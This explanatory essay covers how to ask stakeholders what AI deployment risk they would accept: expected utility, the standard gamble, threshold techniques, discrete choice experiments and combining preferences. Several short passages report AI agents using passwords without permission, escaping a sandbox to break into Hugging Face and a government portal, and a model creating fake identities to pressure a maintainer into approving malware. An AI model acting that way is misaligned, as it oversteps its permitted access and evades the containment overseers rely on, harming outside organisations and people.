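# Asking stakeholders how much AI deployment risk they would accept

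## The question put to stakeholders, and the terms needed to follow it

A company that releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system risks causing harm in return for some benefit, and other people share in both. A stakeholder is anyone who has an interest in whether the system is released because they make it, work on it, use it or could be affected by it. A developer, regulator or academic can ask stakeholders what chance of a particular harm they would accept in return for a particular benefit. This is called elicitation when it follows a set structure so that the answers can inform a decision. Most elicitation techniques come from decision theory, health economics and the regulation of hazardous industries. They have only recently been applied to AI, mainly to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

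### One agent, three options

Suppose a company has built an AI agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can browse the web, run code and send messages without a person approving each step. Customers would use it for bookkeeping or software repairs. It did well in testing, except in a few runs where it used passwords without permission. Management can release the agent fully, to anyone who pays; release it with limits, such as only to vetted business customers and without unrestricted internet access; or hold it back for a year for more in-house testing. Real developers face similar options. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists deployment, delay, restriction and additional safety measures as the courses of action a company has to choose between.

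Here, a "serious incident" means that the agent breaks into an outside organisation within twelve months and knocks out, for a week, a service that people depend on. Full release brings the largest benefit and the highest chance of such an incident, and limits reduce both. Withholding the agent still carries some risk because it runs inside the company. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributed much of the activity to a research model that it kept for internal use only. The case shows that the risk from a withheld model is not zero, but it is a poor guide to how often such a model causes trouble, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for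 those tests.

Delaying deployment also has drawbacks. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused the general release of its new advanced models in November 2026, its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also rejected a complete stop, on the grounds that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first, as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Even if one doubts a chief executive's reasons for not stopping, the customers who would have used the agent do lose something, and a comparison of the options has to count that loss.

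Each option carries some risk, and choosing one means accepting that risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a company that deploys a system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. They observed that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. A company that deploys a system without a stated limit still accepts some risk, but it leaves everyone, perhaps including its own board, with nothing to check the decision against.

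### Belief and preference

Arguments about a release like this one tend to mix two questions. The first is how likely a serious incident is under each option. The answer is a belief, which test results, past incidents and expert judgement can inform. The second is how high a chance of an incident is acceptable in return for the benefit. The answer is a preference, which no test of the agent can supply. Risk management standards separate the two, as Ziosi and colleagues describe: risk analysis works out how likely and how severe a harm is, and risk evaluation compares the result with criteria that the organisation chose beforehand. People are less careful in everyday debate, where "It's too dangerous" can express either a high estimate of the risk or a low tolerance for it.

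In an invented example, Anna, Bruno and Clara all accept the same estimates of the chance of a serious incident: 2% under full release, 0.5% under limited release and 0.1% if the company holds the agent back. In decision theory, each option is a lottery, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Full release gives a 98% chance of its benefits without a serious incident and a 2% chance of the same benefits with one.

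To rank the lotteries, each person needs a utility for every outcome. A utility is a number for how much the person values the outcome, scaled so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value. The expected value is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose all three people value the benefits of full release at 100 points, those of limited release at 60, and those of holding back at 0. They differ only in how many points an incident takes away, which is 1,000 for Anna, 10,000 for Bruno and 50,000 for Clara. For Anna, full release has an expected value of 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 80.

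| Option | Benefit | Chance of incident | Anna | Bruno | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 2% | **80** | −100 | −900 |
| Limited release | 60 | 0.5% | 55 | **10** | −190 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0.1% | −1 | −10 | **−50** |

They agree on every probability and end up with three different choices. (The points form a private scale for each person, incidentally. Adding Anna's to Clara's would need a further argument.)

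Another stakeholder, David, minds an incident as much as Anna does but believes that full release carries a 10% chance of one and limited release 1%. Full release comes to 0 for him and limited release to 50, so he sides with Bruno. A show of hands would count two votes for limited release without showing that Bruno and David have different reasons. After better tests, David might accept that the true figures are 2% and 0.5%, and he would then choose full release, as Anna does. The same tests would not change Bruno's choice, because he already believed those figures. Bruno would switch to full release if the agent were made safe enough that full release carried less than a 0.9% chance of an incident, with limited release still at 0.5%.

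In practice the two answers influence each other. People who want a release have a motive to estimate its risk low. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main objections to fixed limits on risk, since a company can exploit the uncertainty in its own estimates to stay under the limit. They suggest using outside assessors, or splitting a risk into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. Either remedy makes it harder for one person who wants a release to sway the whole estimate.

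People may also picture different harms. If Anna thinks of an afternoon's outage and Clara of a hospital without records for a week, their disagreement may have nothing to do with probabilities or values. Anyone who wants a usable answer therefore has to specify the harm, the period, the territory and the kind of causation that counts. The hardest part is choosing the baseline against which to measure the risk. For existing hazards, such as hacking, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds. They would measure it in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise kills far more people when the cause of death is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. It is less clear whether the company should subtract the incidents that a rival's agent would have caused anyway, because if every company does so, each can behave recklessly on the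 ground that the others will.

### Preferences in words, in conduct and in rules

Researchers infer a stated preference from a person's answers to questions about hypothetical choices, such as whether Bruno would approve the release at 1%. They infer a revealed preference from what a person or organisation does. Some regulators have used revealed preferences to set limits on risk, by looking at the danger that people accept when they drive or that society tolerates from a comparable industry.

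Conduct reflects a real choice, but it again combines belief and preference. An outsider who watches the company release its agent cannot tell whether management minds an incident as little as Anna does or thinks the chance of one is tiny. Many of the people an incident would hurt have also never made a choice from which anyone could infer their beliefs or preferences. There is little alternative to asking them, although answers about imaginary situations are open to doubt.

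Once somebody has settled on a preference, they can turn it into a rule for later decisions. A risk threshold is a limit, stated as a probability and severity of harm, above which the risk is not acceptable. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For the agent, the company might set a limit of a 1% chance of a serious incident in twelve months. The limit doesn't mention benefits, but the company should consider them when setting it, because a more useful system can justify a looser limit.

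A capability threshold is a specified ability that triggers safety measures or a halt once a model has it. For example, the company might rule that only vetted customers may use the agent if it can break into an ordinary corporate network unaided. Such a rule is much easier to apply than a limit on risk, because testers can try the agent on a network, whereas estimates of risk from frontier AI are still highly unreliable. But a capability is only a proxy for risk, since the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

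It is also hard to tell whose preferences a capability threshold reflects. Those who set it rely on a belief about how likely harm becomes at that level of capability and a judgement that this likelihood is too high, but neither appears in the threshold itself. A critic who finds the threshold too lax cannot tell from it alone whether to dispute the belief or the judgement. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

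### Who can answer

Standards bodies define stakeholders broadly. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one standard for self-driving cars from the engineering association IEEE lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates alongside drivers. They add that methods for involving affected people systematically remain limited or little used. Long lists also don't specify what each group can judge. For a frontier AI release, five groups matter most, and one person can belong to several.

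Developers, meaning the companies and those who run them, know what their models can do and how customers use them. They gain revenue and a lead over rivals from deployment. They can lose money and reputation through an incident, but much of the damage falls on others, which is the usual reason for not letting developers set the limit on risk. Governments hold intelligence that developers lack about malicious actors and weak points in society, so neither side has all the information needed for a good estimate.

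An AI developer's staff may have seen the awkward test results themselves. Their pay, and often shares in the company, give them a stake in the launch, and they may also have to live with having built the system. An engineer can disagree with management about how large the risk is or how much of it to accept, and the company's official position will not show that disagreement.

Outside experts in security, biology or AI safety can compare the agent with other hazards, though they often depend on the developer for access to it. Their training is a reason to give weight to their probability estimates, but a much weaker reason to give weight to their preferences. An expert can know better than Clara how likely an outage is without knowing better how bad a week without hospital records would be for her.

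Users know better than anyone else what the agent is worth to them. They also face risks, since an agent with access to a person's accounts can do damage there, but they can read the terms and stop using the agent.

The last group consists of people exposed without choosing to be, such as the patients of a hospital whose systems the agent disrupts. They typically know the least about the model, though they know the most about how its failure would harm them. They get some indirect benefit, such as cheaper services or better medicine, but cannot opt out. Koessler and colleagues mention the consent of affected individuals as one established ground for calling a risk acceptable. A release that could affect anyone with an internet connection seems unlikely to meet that condition.

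### From the Seoul pledge to the incidents of 2026

Governments formally put the question of acceptable AI risk to companies at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had secured. The signatories agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that, in the extreme case, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

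The full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA's copy, partly answers who decides which risks are intolerable. Companies should define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, and explain how they arrived at them. The wording on public involvement is weaker. Companies will explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks and the adequacy of the safety framework, so a company could comply by reporting that they take no part. The text also allows companies to define thresholds in terms of model capabilities, so a signatory can comply without giving a probability of harm. The commitments are voluntary, and they let each company decide whether to ask anyone beyond its trusted actors what risk they would accept.

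Two years later, the people exposed to the risk without choosing it were easier to identify. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics but did not reach any personal data. During testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malware, and continued after Anthropic told it that it was dealing with real people. Industry critics blame many of these events on the companies' lax security. If they are right, the events are better evidence of how firms run tests than of how models will behave once customers have them.

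OpenAI notified more than 100 outside organisations that its agents might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide in *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). That figure includes minor interference with websites as well as break-ins. Developers responded with pauses and withheld models. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards and seeking an injunction and civil penalties. No court had tested the allegations when IBTimes UK reported the suit in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

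## Measuring one person's trade-offs between benefit and risk

The example of Anna, Bruno and Clara specified how many points each would lose from a serious incident, such as 1,000 for Anna and 50,000 for Clara. For real people, researchers have to infer these numbers from choices, which is possible only if the choices are orderly enough for such numbers to exist.

### The axioms and the scale they give

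In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries, or gambles with known probabilities, meet four conditions called axioms, then each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she prefers full release to limited release, and limited release to holding back, she also prefers full release to holding back. Continuity means that if she ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst, there is some probability, strictly between zero and one, at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as getting the middling outcome for sure. Independence means that adding the same chance of a third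 outcome to two lotteries doesn't change which one she prefers. If Anna prefers full to limited release, a 10% chance that a regulator will block whichever one the company picks should not reverse her preference.

Anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. The theorem doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale, so we can change both, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, without changing anyone's choices. Here, full benefit without an incident is 1, and full benefit with a serious incident is 0. Anna valued the benefits of full release at 100 points and those of limited release at 60, so a limited release without an incident has a utility of 0.96 for her on the new scale. The same outcome has a utility of 0.996 for Bruno and 0.9992 for Clara.

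Expected utility is also linear in probabilities, so each additional percentage point of incident risk lowers it by the same amount, whether the risk rises from 0 to 1% or from 50% to 51%. A few answers are therefore enough to predict how a person would judge any other mixture of the same outcomes, which makes measurement practical. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, rely on this linearity in a model of AI deployment. Their lotteries are mixtures of release options, such as sending 90% of traffic to a powerful but risky model and the rest to a sturdier one. A stakeholder approves a mixture if its expected utility reaches her acceptability threshold.

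Not everyone accepts that rationality requires linearity. Stefánsson (2017), using a life-and-death gamble as his test case, considers linearity the main reason the orthodox theory is too strict about attitudes to risk. Someone might reasonably give more to reduce a risk of death from 1% to zero than from 31% to 30%. Linearity also leads to an odd way of valuing life, which Chanel and Chichilnisky describe as using the low probability of death that a person would accept for extra pay. If a worker accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $500, scaling up in proportion values her life at $5 million, yet she would almost certainly refuse to die for that sum.

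### Refusing any chance of extinction

People object to continuity for a different reason. Felix, for example, tolerates some chance of a hospital outage but no chance of human extinction, whatever he gets in return. An interviewer asks him to consider a gamble between the best release and extinction, and to say what chance of the best release would make it as good as a certain limited release. His only answer is 100%. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best release is 1, limited release must then be 1 as well. So must holding back and every other outcome that humanity survives, so the scale doesn't show that Felix likes some of these outcomes much better than others.

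One fix is to move the zero point and give extinction a utility of minus infinity. This fails if every option carries some chance of extinction, even one in a billion, because every option then has an expected utility of minus infinity and the theory cannot rank them.

A better repair is to treat Felix's preferences as lexical, meaning that he compares the chance of extinction first and considers everything else only in a tie. Bartha, DesRoches and Steel model the precautionary principle this way. According to *A trilemma for the lexical utility model*, their model satisfies all the standard axioms except continuity, which may fail for gambles with a possible catastrophe.

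Felix can now rank the options, but two estimates of extinction risk will hardly ever tie, so the benefits hardly ever count. He would give up a cure for cancer to lower the risk by one part in a trillion. His choice also depends entirely on the least reliable number in the exercise, and a tiny error in that number can change it. His rule doesn't commit him to caution about AI either. If he believed that releasing a system would very slightly lower the total risk of extinction, say by helping to prevent pandemics, he would have to favour release whatever else the system did.

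Is he irrational? A common reply is that everybody takes such risks, since people will cross a road again to pick up a £5 note despite a minute chance of being killed. But how people treat risks to their own lives is rather weak evidence about what reason requires when the outcome is that everyone would die.

A better argument ranks all outcomes from best to worst, with only a slight difference between neighbours, and moves down the ranking one step at a time. Felix presumably accepts some chance of dropping one place in return for a chance of rising one. If some cut in probability always makes up for the bad result getting slightly worse, then repeating this step leaves him willing to accept some chance of the very worst outcome. To reject that conclusion, he must name a step down the ranking that no cut in probability makes up for. He could name the step from a disaster with a few survivors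 to one with none, arguing that only extinction closes off the whole future. That position is consistent, but it means he will accept some risk of a disaster that kills nearly everyone in return for a benefit.

Other theorists change the axioms so that catastrophes weigh more without overriding everything else. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) argues that the standard axioms leave decisions insensitive to low-probability events with major irreversible consequences, and proposes axioms that require sensitivity to both rare and frequent events. A person whose choices satisfy these axioms maximises a weighted combination of expected utility and a second criterion, which reflects the desire to avoid improbable catastrophes. An interviewer would have to measure the weight on the second criterion as well as the utilities, but the usual elicitation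 methods measure only the utilities.

### Standard gamble and certainty equivalent

The standard gamble is an interview question based on the continuity axiom. Emma, another invented stakeholder, chooses between a guaranteed limited release with no incident and a full release that has some probability of full benefits and no incident, and otherwise results in a serious incident. The interviewer varies the probability until Emma is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at 97%, the utility of limited release is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97. Her maximum acceptable risk is then 3%, the highest chance of a serious incident she would accept to move from limited to full release.

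Emma's 3% limit applies only when the alternative is a limited release with no risk of the incident. If limited release carries a 0.5% chance of the same incident, its expected utility drops to 0.995 × 0.97, or about 0.965, and Emma should tolerate up to about 3.5% under full release. If the alternative were holding back, which she presumably likes less, her limit would be higher still. A maximum acceptable risk is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the benefit and the alternative.

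The calculation assumes that Emma satisfies the axioms and weighs probabilities at their stated values. If she reacts to a 3% chance as though it were 6%, the true utility of limited release is 0.94, and the interviewer has mistaken her overweighting of a small probability for a dislike of incidents.

Very small risks are harder to measure. To state her 0.9992 directly, Clara would need an intuitive sense of the difference between 99.9% and 99.95%, which few people have. An interviewer can avoid this problem by using an intermediate outcome, such as a one-day outage. Suppose Clara finds a guaranteed one-day outage as bad as an 8% chance of a serious incident. She also finds guaranteed limited release as good as full release with a 1% chance of a one-day outage. Multiplying 1% by 8% gives her limit for a serious incident, 0.08%, without her having to consider any probability below 1%. This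 technique uses the same reasoning as the step-by-step argument against Felix. However, errors in her answers also multiply. If her first answer should have been 16%, her limit should be 0.16%.

With the certainty equivalent, the interviewer instead fixes the gamble and varies the sure outcome. The interviewer might ask Emma how many customers an incident-free release would have to reach to be as good as a full release to 10,000 customers with a 3% chance of a serious incident. If she says 4,000, an incident-free release to 4,000 customers has a utility of 0.97. Repeating the question with incident chances of 1%, 10% and 50% traces a curve of utility against release size.

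This method requires an outcome with a fine scale, such as customers, revenue or months of delay, and Emma must always prefer more of it (or always less). The other assumptions are the same as for the standard gamble. One advantage is that the interviewer can choose a probability that Emma can picture, while she adjusts something more familiar than a probability.

### Moving one risk until the choice changes

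People find it hard to say exactly when they become indifferent between two options. With the threshold technique they don't have to, because they only choose between the options while the researchers change the level of one risk.

Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment*, measured how much treatment risk 982 members of the British public would accept. The participants imagined that they had a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years. They could do nothing, or take a treatment that cut the chance to 20% but carried a 5% chance of mild side effects, a 2% chance of a serious infection and a 0.02% chance of a serious side effect. The researchers then raised or lowered one of these risks, depending on the first answer, and kept the other two fixed. They asked at most two such follow-up questions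 before moving on to the next risk. Participants who accepted even the highest risk offered could name their own maximum, and those who refused the lowest said whether they would take any risk.

Each person's answers give an interval between a level of risk she accepted and a higher level she refused. Researchers then run a regression on these intervals to estimate the average limit. They don't need a utility scale. They assume only that a person who refuses one level of risk would also refuse a higher one, and that her limit for one risk is meaningful when the other risks are held constant.

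For Emma, an interviewer could start at a 1% risk and double or halve it until her choice changes. If each question halves the interval, and she never gives an answer she would take back, seven questions narrow it from the full 0–100% to less than one percentage point. Fourteen narrow it to less than a hundredth of a point.

Choo and colleagues show how far such a search can go when preferences are linear in probabilities. In one of their examples a stakeholder has utilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 for three options and approves of any mixture worth at least 0.6. An interviewer who knows none of these figures asks about each option alone and hears yes, yes, no. She then looks for the mixtures at which the answer changes. Between the third option and the first, it changes at half and half. Between the third and the second, only the second option on its own will do. These two points determine every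 other answer: the stakeholder approves exactly when twice the share of the first option plus the share of the second is at least 1. The utilities themselves remain unknown, and nobody needs them for the decision. But if the stakeholder's preferences bend with the probabilities, as Stefánsson thinks they rationally may, two points are not enough. (Choo and colleagues go on to search for mixtures that a whole group accepts.)

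### Swing weighting

Releases differ in several benefits and risks. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* sets out the standard theory for choices with several attributes. In its simplest form, a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of how well the option does on each attribute. Swing weighting is a way to find the weights.

Emma sees a list of three improvements, each from a worst to a best level: the chance of a serious incident falls from 5% to 1%, the benefit rises from 60 points to 100, and the launch moves from a year from now to today. She picks the improvement she wants most, which automatically gets a rating of 100, and rates the others against it. If she gives 100 to the lower risk, 60 to the benefit and 40 to the earlier launch, dividing by the total of 200 produces weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each of the four percentage points of risk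 is then worth 0.125, and each of the 40 points of benefit is worth 0.0075. These values imply that she would accept 0.6 percentage points more risk for ten more points of benefit, and 2.4 more for the full 40-point gain from limited to full release.

Researchers who distrust the points can use the ranking alone. One standard formula gives five attributes weights of about 0.46, 0.26, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, from the highest ranked to the lowest. Everyone who ranks the attributes in the same order then gets the same weights, even if some care much more about the top attribute than others do.

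The weights apply only to the ranges on the list. If the risk had fallen from 2% to 1%, Emma should have given that change far fewer points. If she gives "safety" 100 points regardless of the range, she is rating the importance of safety in general, and the limit calculated from her answer is meaningless.

Adding up the weighted scores also assumes that how much Emma minds an incident doesn't depend on the size of the benefit. Suppose she is offered a choice of two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings a large benefit without an incident, and tails brings a small benefit with one. In the second, heads brings a large benefit with an incident, and tails brings a small benefit without one. Both tosses offer the same chance of a large benefit and the same chance of an incident, so the weighted sum implies that Emma is indifferent between them. If she especially dreads an incident that comes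 with only a small benefit, she will prefer the second toss, and the weighted sum will misrepresent her preferences.

Emma also never chooses a gamble in this exercise. Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024) report in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* that researchers disagree about what this implies. Some regard swing weighting as merely a ranking method, while others trace it to the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

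### The discrete choice experiment

In a discrete choice experiment, Emma sees two releases side by side, each with its own benefit, risk and launch date, and picks one, or "no release" if that option is offered. She usually does this for about a dozen pairs. The researchers vary the attributes separately across the pairs so that they can estimate how much each one influences her choices without asking her to state a limit or weight.

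The model behind the estimates assumes that the utility of an option has a measurable part, V, and a random part for everything the researchers cannot see. Suppose that for Emma V is 0.06 times the points of benefit minus 0.30 times the percentage points of risk. With the usual assumption about the random part, the probability that she picks A over B is

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)).

This is the logit model. A computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

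Ten points of benefit add 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 to V, and each percentage point of extra risk subtracts 0.30, so Emma's maximum acceptable risk for that benefit is 0.6 / 0.30 = 2 percentage points. The model predicts that she picks the riskier release 57% of the time at 1 percentage point of extra risk, 50% at 2 and 43% at 3. Her choices shift gradually around the limit, so it is not the level of risk at which she would always refuse.

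The weights also give a utility to options that Emma never saw. *Protective Behaviour of Citizens to Transport Accidents Involving Hazardous Materials*, an experiment on how people near waterways would react to such accidents, notes this feature of the method. It lets researchers ask far fewer questions. The arthritis survey also contained a choice experiment, in which six attributes allowed 1,296 combinations before the researchers excluded some impractical ones. The researchers covered the rest with 60 pairs and gave each participant 15 of those pairs.

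Dividing the weight of a benefit by the weight of one percentage point of risk gives the maximum acceptable risk only if every point has the same weight. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, derive this ratio from expected utility and then allow the weight to vary. They use the choices of 419 people in an earlier survey about heart-failure devices. An improvement from marked to mild symptoms was worth 1.53 on the model's scale. Raising the risk of death within 30 days from 1% to 2% subtracted only 0.36, and the next two percentage points subtracted about 1.13 each. The maximum acceptable risk for that improvement was therefore an increase of 2.0 percentage points.

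They also point out that a person who accepts each of several risks alone may not accept them all together. Suppose a benefit is worth 5 units, and each percentage point of risk of either of two harms takes away half a unit. A person would accept a 10% chance of either harm alone, but not a 10% chance of both, because the combined loss would be twice the benefit. If the two risks are equal, the most she would accept is 5% of each. Even 3.5% of each can be too much if the first few points of risk matter most to her, while 7% of each can be acceptable if the later points matter most. So a company that elicits a 2% limit for break-ins and a 2% limit for large data leaks, each in return for the same benefit, cannot let both risks reach 2%.

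### Why one person can have two limits

The three methods give different limits on the added risk Emma would accept to move from limited to full release. The standard gamble gave 3% and swing weighting gave 2.4 percentage points. The choice model gives 8 percentage points, because full release adds forty points of benefit and she would accept 2 percentage points of risk for every ten. These numbers are invented, but real differences can be this large.

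In the arthritis survey, Veldwijk and colleagues gave the same people both a threshold technique exercise and a choice experiment, with the same treatment benefit in each.

| Harm | Highest risk shown in the choice experiment | Limit from the choice experiment | Limit from the threshold technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild side effects | 10% | 50.8 points | 18.1 points |
| Serious infection | 5% | 14.0 points | 10.2 points |
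| Serious side effects | 0.1% | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |

The confidence intervals overlapped for the two serious harms but were far apart for mild side effects. For mild side effects, the limit estimated from the choice experiment was five times the highest risk shown to participants. The researchers calculated it by extending the line through the two highest risk levels, so the estimate depends on people minding the fortieth percentage point of risk about as much as the tenth.

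A mild side effect also looks more important in the threshold task, where it is the only thing that changes between questions, than in a choice experiment, where it can look trivial beside a serious infection and the chance of arthritis itself. The researchers also suspect that the starting risk of 5% shifted the threshold answers towards that figure, which is one of several known biases in such answers.

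Swing weighting tends to produce more even weights than a choice experiment does. In the other study by Veldwijk and colleagues, 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium completed both tasks. Five-year survival received 59% to 63% of the total weight in the choice experiment, but 31% to 33% in swing weighting, where patients assigned points to each feature. The Italian patients' average weights imply that one extra percentage point of survival was worth about 6.6 percentage points of risk of extreme tiredness in the choice experiment and 2.9 in swing weighting. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, found an even larger difference between the methods among 459 Dutch adults with diabetes. The most important feature of a glucose monitor weighed 14.9 times as much as the least important one in the choice experiment, but only 1.4 times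 as much in swing weighting. Respondents can give every feature 80 or 90 points in swing weighting, whereas choosing between two devices forces them to give something up.

Similar averages can hide large differences between the limits that two methods produce for the same person. In *Means Can Be Deceiving*, Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026) asked 249 people how much extra five-year mortality they would accept from a device for treating narrowed arteries in exchange for a lower risk of repeat procedures. The mean limits were almost identical, at 13.0% from the choice experiment and 13.8% from the threshold technique, but for 48.2% of individuals the two limits differed by more than two percentage points. This matters if the aim is to find out what one board member or hospital director would accept. A dozen choices provide little information about a single person, so the usual statistical models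 also draw on everyone else's answers. Part of the disagreement is therefore noise in the individual estimates rather than a real change of mind.

If Emma's answers range from 2.4% to 8%, a decision-maker learns that she accepts a 1% risk and refuses a 20% risk, and that her response to 5% depends on how the question is asked. None of her answers is the "true" limit, but the interviewer can show her that they conflict and ask which one she stands by.

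Some people won't accept any risk in exchange for a benefit, so they have no limit to measure. In the arthritis survey, 27 participants, about 3%, refused every risk in the threshold questions. Only 12 of those 27 also declined treatment every time in the choice experiment. The other 15 apparently accepted some risk when the question took a different form, so refusing every risk in one survey doesn't prove that someone holds a principle like Felix's. That person may have been confused, doubted the promised benefit, or found all the risk levels offered too high.

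Researchers often set such people aside, since a ratio of benefit to risk means nothing for someone who ignores the benefit. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, a survey of patients with the blood cancer multiple myeloma, sorted respondents into classes by the pattern of their choices and reported limits only for the class that traded benefit against risk. Those patients would accept up to an 8% risk of death from treatment in return for two more years without relapse. The 8% does not apply to the class that only minimised the risk of death, which older patients without a college degree were more likely to belong to. An AI company that reported only the traders' limit would leave out its firmest opponents.

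### Choosing a method

| Method | Task for the respondent | Very small probabilities | Outcomes nobody has experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Adjust a probability until indifferent | Poor, unless the interviewer works through an intermediate outcome | Possible for any outcome she can picture |
| Certainty equivalent | Adjust a sure outcome until indifferent | Better, as the interviewer sets the probability | Needs a sure outcome with a fine scale |
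| Threshold technique | Answer a few choices about one risk | Good if the steps are small, but the starting point matters | One harm to explain |
| Swing weighting | Rank and rate improvements | Poor if she ignores the size of the swing | A facilitator can talk her through it |
| Discrete choice experiment | Make a dozen or more choices | Reliable only within the levels shown | Several attributes to explain at once |

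Choice experiments are easier for respondents than their reputation suggests. In the arthritis survey, 71.7% of participants found them easy or very easy to understand, against 64.7% for the threshold technique. The Dutch diabetes patients also found choices easier than swing weighting. However, these respondents were mostly members of online survey panels, and people can find a task easy and still do it badly. Running a choice experiment takes a statistical design, a pilot and usually hundreds of respondents, which rules it out for a company's board or a small safety team. The same difficulty arose in *Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies*, a study plan for the rare disease haemophilia, and its criteria for choosing a method included a small minimum sample and suitability for an unsupervised survey.

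The threshold technique looks like the best first choice for measuring one person's limit on one serious harm. Veldwijk and colleagues likewise consider it better suited to finding differences between people in a small group, particularly over serious harms. They prefer the choice experiment for several risks of differing severity.

No method works well for the probabilities that matter most for catastrophic risk. In the arthritis choice experiment, the chance of a serious side effect was 1, 20 or 100 in 100,000. Going by the published weights, each additional case between 1 and 20 reduced utility about fifteen times as much as each additional case between 20 and 100. Participants probably noticed the presence of a grave risk and paid less attention to its size, although the weights may reflect their real preferences. The limit of 1.2% comes from extending the lower rate, measured between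 20 and 100, to twelve times the highest risk shown. An AI survey about a one-in-a-million harm would have to show people risks around one in a million and check whether their answers change when the risk becomes ten times larger.

Nobody can describe life after an AI catastrophe the way arthritis patients can describe arthritis, and many people will not have had a preference about it until someone asked. Interviews help because a facilitator can explain the outcome and notice when the respondent has pictured something else. Swing weighting was originally a method for such interviews. Another option is to ask for a range. *Validity of Willingness to Pay Measures under Preference Uncertainty* compared two surveys about an unfamiliar technology, the reflection of sunlight away from the Earth to counteract climate change. One survey collected a single figure for what each person would pay, and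 the other collected a lower and an upper bound. Emma could similarly put her limit for the risk of a catastrophe between one in a million and one in ten thousand. If the estimated risk of a release is one in a thousand, she rejects it at either end of her range, so she does not need a more precise limit to decide.

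## Combining answers from people with different limits

Suppose an interviewer has measured how much risk Anna, Bruno and Clara would accept, and trusts the results. Anna would accept a 4% chance of a serious incident to get a full release instead of a limited release with no risk, while Bruno would accept 0.4% and Clara 0.08%. The company can run the agent at only one level of risk. It could choose that level by adding up everyone's utilities, holding a vote, or requiring all three to approve the release.

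### Adding up utilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports combining people's preferences by adding their utilities. Suppose that the members and the group all rank lotteries in ways that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the group never goes against a preference all its members share. Then the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Anyone who wants a consistent group policy on risk that respects unanimous preferences must therefore add utilities, even if they aren't a utilitarian.

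The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and each person's points are on their own scale. The original example set the benefits of full release at 100 points for everyone and let the loss from an incident differ. The scale from the standard gamble would be equally valid, with full benefits worth 1 if there is no incident and 0 if there is one. Switching to that scale would change the totals without changing anyone's choices.

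| Option | Total if the benefit is worth the same to everyone | Total if an incident is equally bad for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | −920 | 2.9400 |
| Limited release | −125 | **2.9402** |
| Hold back | **−61** | 2.8850 |

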